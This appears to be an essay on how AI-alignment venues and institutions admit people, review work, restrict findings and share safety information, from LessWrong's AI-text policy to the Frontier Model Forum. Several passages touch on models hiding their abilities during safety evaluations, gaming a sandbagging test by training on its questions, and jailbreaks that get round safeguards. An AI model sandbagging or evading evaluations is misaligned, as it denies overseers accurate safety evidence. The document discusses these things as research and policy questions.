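Every submission to the Alignment Forum also goes to LessWrong, so LessWrong's rules on using AI affect both sites. LessWrong forbids first-time writers to submit any AI-generated text. Under its original guidance, established users could use AI as a writing or research assistant but could not post its output with little or no editing. LessWrong later updated the policy when it introduced new editing software.

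Moderators enforce the policy with Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Some newcomers insisted they hadn't used AI, so Ruby (2026), in *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, tested the program on 1,226 passages that people posted on LessWrong before 2020. Ruby chose passages that seemed likely to fool Pangram, but it flagged none of them, so its rate of false alarms on such passages is probably below 1 in 400.

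Ruby also checked 80 posts by newcomers and 80 by established users for each year. In 2026 Pangram flagged 74 percent of the newcomers' posts and 6 percent of the established users', up from 16 and 3 percent in 2024. At the 2026 rate, it would flag about 740 of every 1,000 posts by newcomers, and on average probably fewer than one of those would be by someone who wrote every word themselves. By this measure, it's far more accurate than the hypothetical screens for malice and quality discussed earlier.

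However, posts from before 2020 can't show how the program treats people writing now, who may have picked up phrases from AI or used it to correct their English. The test also doesn't measure how many good ideas the rule keeps out. A researcher working in a second language could have a sound argument but submit a machine-written draft. By late 2026, curl's maintainers found that AI-assisted security reports were typically accurate. But they can check a reported flaw by running the code, while a LessWrong moderator has no equally quick way to check an alignment argument.

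The Alignment Journal plans to let authors and reviewers use AI freely, as long as they take responsibility for what they submit. Its editors may run an AI detector, but will treat a positive result only as a reason to look more closely. Riedel, one of the two managing editors, expects that editors can reject poor submissions by hand at first, but doesn't know how soon they will need automated help. Screening by hand is easier for a new journal with few submissions than for a busy public forum.

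### What the Alignment Journal accepts

For each paper, one of the Alignment Journal's eight senior editors usually recruits an action editor to run the review. All eight hear appeals, including the editor who supervised the original decision, unless that editor steps aside. Complaints about editors' conduct can go to the ombudsman. The Alignment Forum's published rules include neither an appeals process nor a route for conduct complaints.

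The journal's scope is narrow. The importance of a paper's main claim must survive "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". A theorem, a precise conceptual argument, or a proof that some approach won't work can meet this standard. The editors particularly want more negative results. They also welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced models.

The editors decline many other papers without review, including those that only present a benchmark or dataset and evaluations of a model's capabilities or tendencies that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance. Work on attacks and defences has to engage with theory. An interpretability paper that reports findings from inside a model also needs a formal claim about what such findings can establish. For now, the editors are unlikely to consider papers on governance, ethics or security engineering.

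A good experimental researcher could therefore work on alignment for years without producing anything the Alignment Journal would accept. Rejecting this work would be consistent with the journal's standards, and machine-learning conferences publish plenty of experimental research. But the journal also aims to identify the best alignment research for outsiders, including funders. If funders use it as a general guide to who is good, capable people could miss out on money and jobs because they work on subjects it doesn't cover.

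Authors must post a public preprint under their own names before the journal will consider a paper. Anyone can then read the work whatever the editors decide, which makes a wrongful rejection less harmful. But unknown authors can't rely on anonymity to protect them from reviewers who prefer familiar names.

The preprint rule also prevents the journal from controlling the release of dangerous results. In 1940 Gregory Breit's committee could hold back papers on fission because journal editors sent them to the committee before printing. The Alignment Journal's editors normally see a paper when it is already public, so an author who is worried about a finding needs to get advice elsewhere before making the paper public.

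Once a paper passes the editors' first check, the journal lists it online and anyone can volunteer to review it, though editors still assess the volunteer's expertise. This may attract people unknown to the editors who are keen to read the paper. The authors' friends and rivals also have a motive to volunteer. The journal considers this bias no worse than the one created by the common practice of letting authors suggest reviewers, and its editors will typically invite at most one person suggested by an author.

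The Alignment Journal announced on 22 October 2026 that it had opened submissions to everyone, as it had planned to do that month. Its website afterwards listed four papers under review, which needed nine reviewers in total but had only three. Two of the papers had none. It was too early to judge the scheme, but volunteers had not yet solved the shortage of reviewers.

### The ODYSSEY trial of paid review

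The journal's organisers first tried paying reviewers for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, the 2025 conference in the ILIAD series. They offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. For each accepted paper, one reviewer could earn another $100 by writing a public "reviewer abstract", a summary of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely audience. This cost about $850 a paper, for an average of two and a half reviews and one abstract.

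Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to reply to authors after the conference, possibly because their payment didn't depend on how quickly they replied. The conference deadline may also have hurried the first reports. When the Alignment Journal described the trial, the organisers had not yet paid anyone or surveyed the participants, and they had no comparison group of unpaid reviewers. The trial shows that such a scheme is workable, but it doesn't show whether paying reviewers improves their reviews.

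The evidence on reviewer abstracts is more encouraging. The organisers had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the wording, but there was very little conflict. The abstracts were also candid. One described its paper's main result as a fairly straightforward, though useful, extension of known work, and another warned that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic. The journal now calls these abstracts review summaries and promises one with every paper it publishes.

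For its own papers, the journal suggested a starting rate of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review. A reviewer would get another $100 for each week they finished ahead of a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the summary. For a 20-page paper, a standard review that arrived a week early would therefore earn $600, and an excellent one that arrived two weeks early would earn $1,500 if the reviewer also wrote the summary. The organisers think an average of about $3,000 a paper is reasonable, since they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

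Paying reviewers can let a community grow larger. In the earlier example of a research club, an author who submitted two papers a year and wrote only one review added 25 hours of work to everyone else's queue. If a funder pays for those hours and enough experts will work for the fee, the community can welcome such authors. At $3,000 a paper, 100 papers a year would cost $300,000. The community would depend more on its funder, which increases the risk of capture. The first year's money came from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools donations from several donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added more.

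Many government researchers can't accept payment, and many foreign students can't because of their visas. The journal plans to let them direct the money to a charity instead, but concedes that this is a much weaker incentive.

AI may eventually reduce the cost of review. The Alignment Journal describes a trial at the AI conference AAAI-26, which gave each of 22,977 submissions one AI-written review for less than $1 apiece. Survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures of quality, especially for finding technical errors. But only 13.8 percent of reviewers said that an AI review had changed their evaluation, and the AI was weak at judging whether work was new or important. Newer models may do better, but for now a selective journal still needs people to judge novelty and importance, which its acceptance decisions depend on most.

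### Selective fellowships and open sprints

Training programmes have to judge people earlier in their careers, often before they have published much. MATS Research runs a selective fellowship in alignment, security and governance. PulseAugur's *ai alignment* lists the autumn 2026 fellowship as running for ten weeks, from 28 September to 5 December.

A low admission rate and successful alumni don't show that a fellowship chooses its members well. A programme may reject most applicants because it has few mentors, and its alumni may succeed because it picked people who would have done well anyway. If 80 percent of a programme's fellows later work in alignment, but so do 70 percent of the equally qualified applicants it rejected, attending the programme accounts for only 10 of those 80 percentage points.

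Apart Research, a nonprofit, begins with open entry and selects later. Anyone can join its sprints, which are weekend events for trying out research ideas. Apart Research's *About* reports more than 8,700 participants and 1,700 projects from over 50 sprints. More than 100 researchers have taken part in its fellowship, which develops promising work further, and the organisation counts over 60 AI safety publications.

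These totals work out to roughly one fellow for every 87 sprint participants. That isn't an admission rate, because many participants may never have wanted a fellowship and some fellows may not have come through a sprint. Even if all 60 publications had grown out of sprint projects, only about one project in 28 would have led to a publication. That would be a poor result for a fellowship but may be quite good for a weekend's work. Participants who discover that they dislike alignment research have also spent only two days finding out.

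Sprints let Apart see what people can do before it offers them anything more, just as Apache's committees watch contributors before inviting them to become committers. Newcomers don't need a degree, or a member to vouch for them as some software projects require. But a weekend sprint favours people who work fast and ideas that quickly produce something to show, so a mathematician who needs three months to find the right definition might look unproductive.

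EleutherAI, an AI research group, has a public Discord server, a set of online chat rooms where newcomers can take part without a formal application. Established members can still ignore what a newcomer writes, which is also a kind of rejection and is even harder to count than an unanswered application.

### Looking for wrongful rejections

Nobody seems to keep good records of rejected applicants to any of these bodies. Apart's totals cover people who took part, and the Alignment Forum doesn't publish how many people it has declined to invite. The 2021 dispute is therefore unusually useful, because the administrator publicly explained the decision. The team had considered the student's case and concluded that the student fell short, at least without more highly relevant papers or excellent references.

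The administrator also admitted to a possible blind spot. The moderators had missed much of the work on interpretability because its researchers could publish in ordinary computer-science journals more easily than people who worked on abstract theories of agents. The administrator had recently come to think this work was more important than they had realised, and expected to "feel really silly" about having judged the student below the bar if the team changed its policy.

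This suggests that wrongful rejections may be concentrated in subjects the judges don't follow. Adding more judges with the same background wouldn't help much. Suppose each of two venues wrongly rejects 30 percent of good researchers in some subject. If their mistakes are independent, both will reject 9 percent, but if they tend to reject the same people, the share could be up to 30 percent. At least four of the Alignment Journal's fifteen editors and advisers have profiles on the Alignment Forum. The journal has also recruited people from neuroscience and pure mathematics, which should make its mistakes somewhat different from the forum's.

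A single case can't show how common such mistakes are. The student had a co-author who was a member and knew a moderator, and was willing to complain in public. Applicants without those advantages may have given up.

The newer rules leave enough evidence for experts to repeat, in a few years, the blind ratings that Halfaker and colleagues used on Wikipedia. Posts that the forum rejects remain on LessWrong. The journal lists papers under review, so outsiders can note which ones it never publishes, and the preprints will still be available. The raters would have to allow for papers withdrawn by their authors, and they would miss any that editors declined before listing, which may be many given the journal's narrow scope.

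A training programme could run a stronger test. If it had 100 places, it could give 90 to the applicants it ranks highest and draw the other ten by lottery from the next 40. Comparing the lottery's winners with its losers would show how much the programme itself helps people, and comparing the winners with the lowest-ranked of the 90 would show whether the ranking is informative near the cut-off.

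One year's lottery would be too small to compare the two groups. If 50 percent of those regular fellows and 30 percent of lottery winners went on to do valuable research, the programme would need about 90 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. One annual programme would need nine years to reach that number, but three similar programmes could reach it in three by pooling their results. The applicants ranked 91st to 100th would no longer be sure of a place, but the programme would lose very little if the selectors can't reliably tell them from the people ranked just below.

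## Alignment groups that restricted research findings or model access

Anyone can read everything on the Alignment Forum, including people who are denied membership. But a few alignment groups have kept findings from outsiders because they feared that work meant to make AI safe would also help people make it more powerful. Companies that own advanced models must also decide who may study those models before release, and how closely.

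### MIRI's undisclosed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, is one of the oldest alignment organisations. Nate Soares (2018), who then led it, announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI called this "nondisclosed-by-default" research.

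MIRI's research aimed at what Soares called deconfusion, which meant learning to think about a subject without constantly lapsing into nonsense. He compared its progress to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, whose intuitions about electricity and magnetism James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could ignore the notebooks and wait for the equations. Soares likewise saw little loss in keeping half-formed ideas private, since explaining them to outsiders took time and seemed to benefit few people.

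Soares worried mainly that a useful insight about alignment might also advance AI in general, and he explained this with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which shows how large the error could be but doesn't make the calculation any faster. If a theory of alignment were like that, he thought MIRI should publish it as widely as possible. Probability theory can't be used on its own to recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. A theory of alignment might be like probability theory, and it could take many years to find out. Soares accepted that this mattered less if powerful AI was already close, because a new theory would then have little time to influence how people built it.

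MIRI also believed that secrecy helped its staff think. Some of them, including Soares, had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose consequences they hadn't had time to check. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. Under the new policy they could discuss an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers only if someone wanted to publish it. This argument works even if none of the ideas are dangerous, but it relies on researchers' impressions of their own productivity.

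Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism, and outside researchers would lose the benefit of its ideas. He thought MIRI could accept these drawbacks because its finances had improved and other groups were already trying to win over the wider field.

MIRI's policy allowed exceptions. One researcher, who came to MIRI after an internship at OpenAI, agreed with MIRI before joining that his work would be public by default. Soares also wanted to be able to show a result to selected groups, such as other closed safety teams, but he gave no procedure for choosing them.

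Outsiders complained that they couldn't judge work they weren't allowed to see. In an online discussion after MIRI's leaders published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, a critic asked for a list of the institute's recent projects and their costs. The critic suggested that even for dangerous projects, MIRI could state the hours spent and roughly what kind of work was involved. An employee replied that MIRI published no such list because it preferred donors who would pay for a range of speculative attempts without asking it to justify each one, not because of secrecy. The critic's request was still reasonable, because staff hours and budgets could tell a donor a good deal without revealing anything hazardous.

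By then MIRI had given up on much of the secret research. In December 2020 it said that the programme it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", since its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. In 2023 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, saying that technical work seemed very unlikely to succeed in time and that politicians and the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected.

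The programme might well have failed in public too, so its failure isn't evidence that secrecy was a mistake. But because of the secrecy, other researchers can't tell which approaches MIRI tried or why it abandoned them, and they may spend years repeating the same work. MIRI could have reduced this risk by setting a date to reconsider each withheld result, as software security groups do with embargoes.

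### Conjecture's three tiers

Conjecture, an alignment company that grew out of the open research group EleutherAI, adopted much more detailed rules. EleutherAI kept working in public, where its members had found it hard to handle dangerous information.

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Projects are classed as secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, particular groups, such as the staff of another alignment organisation, may know about a private one, and anyone may know about a public one. Each secret or private project has a document listing who has access.

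Conjecture's policy covers published techniques as well as new discoveries. Staff may not reveal that Conjecture uses, or is even interested in, a published technique for training models faster, because this would draw attention to the technique. Bostrom called this risk an attention hazard.

Conjecture justified the tiers on the grounds that larger groups are more likely to leak. If each of 30 people has a 95 percent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that none of them will leak is only 21 percent.

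The policy makes private projects hard to publish, because every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree first. Suppose a result is harmless but each member independently has a 10 percent chance of objecting. A three-person project would agree to publish it 73 percent of the time and a ten-person project only 35 percent, even before consulting the outsiders. Starting a project in secret is much easier, because anyone may ask to do so and the person in charge of the policy must justify a refusal.

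Under Conjecture's policy, the chief executive could see every secret and private project and made the final decision on who could join one. He also decided whether a leak was deliberate, and anyone found to have leaked deliberately would be fired. If he was the suspect, a colleague would decide, perhaps with outside reviewers. One reader of the policy worried that a busy executive would hold up projects while researchers waited for permission to talk to one another.

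A more serious problem is that a company profits from hiding a faster way to train models, whether or not publishing it would harm anyone. Under Conjecture's rules, outsiders normally gave their opinion only when someone proposed to publish, so they had no regular way to notice a project that stayed secret for the wrong reasons. The company planned to review the policy every quarter, but the review would be a meeting of its own staff.

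Secrecy was also hard on employees. In its notes on the policy, Conjecture observed that most staff socialised mainly with their colleagues, and that someone who couldn't talk about their work might become isolated and more likely to leak. Two colleagues volunteered as confidants.

### Whether to publish interpretability research

In 2023 a similar argument broke out over the whole field of interpretability. Some people on Twitter worried about H3, a new language model design that they saw as an advance resulting from interpretability research. According to a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study*, a LessWrong post, this concern helped prompt *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023), which collected opinions from several researchers. The commenter didn't think H3 should change anyone's mind very much, since similar papers had appeared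 before.

The best argument for secrecy assumes that interpretability research will succeed. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) wrote that the field was probably not yet close to insights that would make AI much more powerful, and that closing it would hinder its growth. But he expected researchers to find such insights before they understood models well enough to make them safe. By that point, he wanted them to be working in a private network across organisations, whose members would share freely with each other and promise not to use what they learned to build more capable AI.

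Lucius, a contributor to Hobbhahn and Chan's collection, thought researchers would probably need enough understanding to write by hand a program that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-2. Anyone who could do that could probably design much better models. He therefore wanted alignment groups to prepare confidentiality agreements and ways to vet each other in advance, a system the biologists in the H5N1 dispute lacked when they needed it.

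Supporters of publication replied that far more people were working on making AI powerful than on understanding it, so new findings would help interpretability proportionally more. Another contributor, Neel, wanted a large field that included academics, even though some would be excited about more powerful AI. He thought the choice of research topic mattered more than the decision to publish, because research that would do harm if published was probably not worth doing. He also told beginners not to worry, since a first project without a supervisor was very unlikely to produce an important advance.

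A reader of Soares's post argued that supporters of secrecy imagined interpretability as a search for one great insight. The reader thought interpretability would depend more on practical tools, which get better when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them. The reader would accept AI advancing six months faster if everyone could look inside their models in five years.

The two sides disagreed mainly about how much publication would speed up alignment research and AI development. Suppose that at the current pace alignment will take 12 years to solve and dangerous AI will arrive in 10. If open publication speeds up both by 10 percent, they take 10.9 and 9.1 years, and alignment is still too late. If it speeds up alignment by 30 percent and AI development by only 5 percent, they take 9.2 and 9.5 years, and alignment is solved just in time. Nobody knows the real percentages,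 and they probably vary greatly between findings.

Hobbhahn and Chan recommended deciding case by case whether to publish. Researchers would publish most work widely, but if a result had high potential to advance AI, they would first show it to a few trusted people. Hobbhahn and Chan warned that a few decisions would probably account for most of the effect, so a researcher who had safely published five minor results shouldn't assume that a major one would be equally safe. They pointed out that interpretability might have contributed little to AI development so far only because it wasn't yet very good.

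Deciding whom to keep a finding from is harder. Commenters noted that Anthropic published more interpretability research than anyone else and was also building more capable models. If its researchers withheld a finding from the public but shared it with their colleagues, this would give the company an advantage without necessarily slowing AI down. Soares's network would avoid this only if members kept their promise even with colleagues at their own companies. Another contributor, Stephen Casper, suggested that people doing such risky work should have no financial stake in the results.

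Researchers have continued to publish. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) publicly set out the field's unsolved questions. Its authors included academics, nonprofit researchers, and employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the kind of people Soares might have wanted in a closed network. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a page on Stanford University's website, defends the field partly by arguing that close study of attention, the mechanism language models use to relate words to one another, has led to numerous fundamental improvements to AI. This supports Soares's prediction that understanding models would help people improve them, but it doesn't show that publication helped AI development more than alignment.

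### Navaie's disclosure levels and review procedure

MIRI and Conjecture let insiders decide what to withhold. Navaie proposes that researchers who restrict a finding should have to justify the restriction to outsiders. The proposal includes a four-level ladder of disclosure.

| Level | What researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, the method of evaluation and overall results |
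| L1, public with redactions | The same kinds of material without sensitive details, plus a recorded reason |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, but only to approved people who agree to handle it responsibly |
| L3, delayed release | The fact that something exists and why it is restricted, with the material itself to follow later |

The levels separate evidence for a safety claim from details that someone could misuse. Navaie compares this to how drug companies publish the design and results of clinical trials but not the recipe for the drug.

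Each restriction needs approval from a committee of at least the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. The committee must describe who could misuse the material and how, estimate the likelihood and size of the harm, consider ways to reduce it, choose a level, and set a date or condition for reconsidering. A public log lists the members' names and the types of material they withheld. Anyone may challenge the restriction. A new committee then reviews it, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the first decision.

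Suppose a university team develops a test for whether a model is hiding its abilities during safety evaluations. The test consists of 400 questions and a program that analyses the answers. The team wants to withhold the questions because a careless developer could train a model on them, and the model could then pass the test while still hiding its abilities.

The committee agrees that this is plausible and would give people false confidence in the model. It lets the team publish the paper, the program and the overall results at L1, without the questions. Two outside evaluation groups receive the questions at L2. Their access matters because Navaie requires more evidence for claims that influence important decisions. A claim to reduce the risk of deception needs either an independent replication or an attempt by others to break the method. The committee will reconsider in a year, or sooner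 if the team writes replacement questions.

After the log entry appears, another researcher objects that most of the questions probably resemble ones already in print. A second committee compares them, finds that 300 do, and releases those while keeping the other 100 restricted. Under Conjecture's policy, this researcher might never have learned that the questions existed.

The procedure requires researchers to convene a committee only if they want to restrict something, so someone who wrongly thinks a dangerous result is harmless can publish it. This is a large gap, since the rule does nothing about the unilateralist's curse. The lead researcher also sits on the committee, and Navaie doesn't specify who appoints the other members. A public log could draw attention to valuable secrets, much as the disappearance of American fission papers alerted Georgy Flerov.

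Navaie's early evidence is more about the need for outside checks than the procedure itself. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, audit or test of its main claim. With a sample this small, the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28 percent.

### How much of a model evaluators can see

Before releasing an advanced model, developers increasingly ask outside evaluators to test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires participating companies to give these evaluators "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to make this requirement more specific.

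| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions, read its reasoning, switch off safety filters and use a version that doesn't refuse | Subjects in the training data, basic instructions, safeguards and short statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also retrain it on new data and see how likely it was to choose each word | Also how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 working days | Large gains in ability |
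| AL3 | Also examine and change its internal workings | Also full test reports and a detailed account of the training data | More than 20 working days | Step changes in ability, or tests that decide whether to release |

Evaluators often get less than the lowest level of access. The UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

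Charnock and colleagues argue that limited access makes evaluators miss dangerous abilities. When a model refuses a request, an evaluator who can't turn off its safeguards may not know whether it has the ability to help. That matters if someone later finds a way around the safeguards. Evaluators with little time can't write new tests for an unfamiliar model or repeat a test that went wrong. Limited access can also lead evaluators to overestimate a danger.

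Deeper access to a model helps evaluators find rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 500 times has only a 39 percent chance of seeing it, and needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance. If the developer reveals how likely the model was to choose each word, the evaluator can estimate the probability of that answer without waiting for it to appear. Some behaviour may never appear in ordinary questioning, and evaluators may find it only by examining or altering the model's internal workings.

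The best evidence for that last claim comes from models whose weights anyone can download. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators have not yet tried full internal access to a closed model. A developer could test the claim by training a harmless hidden behaviour into a model, much as LIGO planted a false signal, and giving several teams different levels of access. If the teams with AL1 access found the behaviour as often as those with AL3, deeper access would be harder to justify.

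Evaluators with more access could also leak trade secrets or details of weak safeguards, or carry knowledge from one company to a competitor. To reduce these risks, Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the model on the developer's servers, recording what evaluators do, and closing their accounts automatically when the work ends. They think companies could already offer AL2 without serious risk.

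The levels don't settle who should be allowed to evaluate a model. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown details of their safeguards, including known vulnerabilities, to the British and American governments' AI institutes. Government bodies are a fairly easy choice because they can offer secure facilities and are unlikely to compete with the company. Deciding whether to give an independent researcher access is harder, and a developer that decides privately can leave out its critics. Openwall publishes the entry criteria for its closed software-security mailing list and considers applications in public. A developer that did the same could still turn people away, but it would have to explain why it refused anyone who met the criteria.

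Selective access also limits what the public learns. In one case, OpenAI assured the evaluation group METR that its findings didn't contradict the company's own results. METR could report that assurance, but it was much weaker evidence than the results themselves.

### The Columbia Convening's case for openness

Some researchers think controlled access is the wrong approach. In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 people from companies, universities, governments and charities to discuss how openness in AI could improve safety. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports their conclusions.

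Some advocates of open models argue that safety depends on the whole system in which people use a model. Hospitals have used AI to transcribe conversations between doctors and patients, and some transcripts contained violent language and treatments that nobody had mentioned. The developer of the underlying model might never discover such problems, but the people who build and use the medical tool are better placed to find them. With open models and safety software, they can also fix the problems without waiting for the developer. They can keep using a version they have tested, whereas a company may change a closed model without warning.

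Openness could also bring in people with different ideas of what is harmful. A filter designed mainly for American English may miss abuse in another language or block harmless local expressions. A group of evaluators chosen by a few companies is unlikely to notice all of these mistakes.

François and colleagues support their position by citing the history of computer security, where most specialists believe that publishing defensive tools does more good than harm, partly because attackers will often get them anyway. As Shevlane and Dafoe argued, the comparison is weaker where a misuse of AI can't be patched.

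Employees of Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which all benefit from the spread of open models, took part in the convening, as did someone from Google DeepMind. Their report is better evidence of what openness makes possible than of how often openness makes people safer. It acknowledges that open developers lack good safety tests for many languages and have only limited defences for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

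A company can provide much of the benefit of openness without releasing its most powerful model. In 2024 researchers published Gemma Scope, a set of tools for studying the internal workings of Google's open Gemma 2 models. Anyone can use it to develop methods that approved evaluators could later try on closed models.

### Whether secrecy has prevented harm

No alignment group has shown that keeping a finding secret prevented harm. MIRI has not identified a withheld result that would have made AI more powerful, and it says the main programme it was protecting largely failed. Conjecture explained why leaks were likely but gave no way to tell whether its rules had stopped a dangerous one. In the interpretability dispute, the people who wanted more secrecy mostly predicted harm from future discoveries.

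It's hard to prove that withholding a finding did any good, because if it worked, the harm didn't happen. Secrecy in other fields has had clearer aims. Microsoft's team kept its findings about redesigned toxins secret while DNA companies updated their screening software, and could publish once the companies had finished. A finding that speeds up AI development has no equivalent fix, so a group that withholds such a finding has no obvious time to release it, which makes a fixed review date more important.

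Groups could also collect evidence on whether their secrecy works. Suppose a group withholds 20 ideas and leaves a dated description of each with a trusted outsider. Five years later, independent experts check whether anyone else has published the ideas and whether they helped to build more powerful AI. If others had published 15 of them within a year, secrecy would have gained little time. If several were still unknown and the experts thought they would have been useful to AI developers, the group would have a reasonable case that it had delayed something dangerous. Historians eventually saw both the American and German carbon measurements, so they can debate whether hiding Fermi's result mattered.

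## Safety bodies whose members are AI companies

An AI company that finds a dangerous flaw in its own model may have good reason to hide it from the public, but it also has a reason to tell its competitors, because a trick that gets past one model's safeguards may work on others. AI companies have therefore formed bodies to exchange warnings and agree on safety practices. The members of such a body run it from the start and also make the products that need scrutiny, so they can capture it without having to infiltrate it. The harder problem is how outsiders can tell when the body puts its members' interests ahead of public safety.

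### Who belongs to the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. These six were still the only members in June 2026, when the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, described its work to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three criteria. A company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must have a safety record that includes publicly acknowledging the risks of these models, publishing guidelines for managing them, supporting outside research and having a review process that can delay or stop a release. It must also commit to take part in the Forum's activities and help fund them for at least three years.

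The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company eight months behind the leader could therefore qualify, and the membership criteria don't exclude companies that let people download their models. But a university or a civil liberties group can't join, however much it knows about AI safety. The criteria don't specify who decides whether an applicant's safety record is good enough, or whether a rejected company can appeal.

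The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists a board of six, one employee from each member company. Judging by their titles, at least four worked on policy or public affairs. The companies' fees fund the Forum, whose operating revenue was $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. With one seat each, no company can outvote the rest, but nobody on the board represents the people who use the models or might suffer from their misuse.

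The Forum also gives money to outside researchers. The AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme, began in 2023 with contributions from the four founding companies and several philanthropic donors. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, managed the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum then took over the fund, and in November it awarded 11 grants worth more than $5.2 million. The takeover removed a layer of separation between the companies and researchers who study the dangers of their products, and a researcher who hopes for another grant may hesitate to criticise them. The takeover doesn't show that the companies favoured projects that suited them.

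### What members tell one another

In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about frontier AI. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories of information. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which are ways round a model's safeguards. Threats include people who try to gain unauthorised access to a model or tamper with it. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon.

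Members may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or designing tests, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The limit matters because members could also use news of a rival model's new capabilities for commercial advantage. Outsiders have no evident way to check whether members comply.

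Outsiders can read the Frontier Model Forum's entry criteria and technical reports, but they know much less about how members share information with each other. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that this had helped them make their models safer. It doesn't give the number of warnings, companies' response times, or an example of a flaw that one member fixed because another had reported it.

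Some of this secrecy is justified, since a working jailbreak helps attackers until companies fix it. But the Forum could publish an annual count of warnings and the median time to a fix without helping attackers. Openwall's closed list for Linux suppliers publishes such figures. It also limits secrecy to 14 days, whereas the Forum's public descriptions of its agreement mention no time limit. Two weeks may be too short for a jailbreak that is hard to fix.

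The small membership also leaves a gap in protection, because a criminal whose jailbreak stops working on the six companies' models can try it on someone else's. In February 2026 the Forum planned to test sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and in May it was still working on this.

Governments may not hear about a flaw either. The Frontier Model Forum argues that telling other companies about a problem shouldn't trigger a legal duty to report it to a regulator, because companies would then share less. That is plausible, but it means six competitors could know about a serious weakness before any public authority did. The Forum would leave serious incidents to a separate reporting system. How well that system protected the public would depend on which incidents the law covered, and the Forum wants the companies subject to the law to help write the definitions.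 It warns that broad definitions would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, but narrow definitions would also benefit its members.

The Frontier Model Forum has invited outsiders to comment on at least one project, a scale for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is. The scale scores the abilities a jailbreak unlocks and how easily people could find and use it. According to the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, anyone may send comments until 21 December 2026, and the Forum will consult its members before deciding what to change. If the Forum published the comments with its replies, readers could judge whether it had rejected any for commercial reasons.

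### The planned Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI models before release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. He expected AI companies to provide most of the money, because testing would require highly paid experts and a great deal of computing power. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was developing the idea with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

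Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

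李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese article based on The Information's reporting, gives the fullest account of the plan. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing promises, and certify auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should also test models itself, which could duplicate the work of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The companies also hadn't announced what the authority could do to a member that broke the rules.

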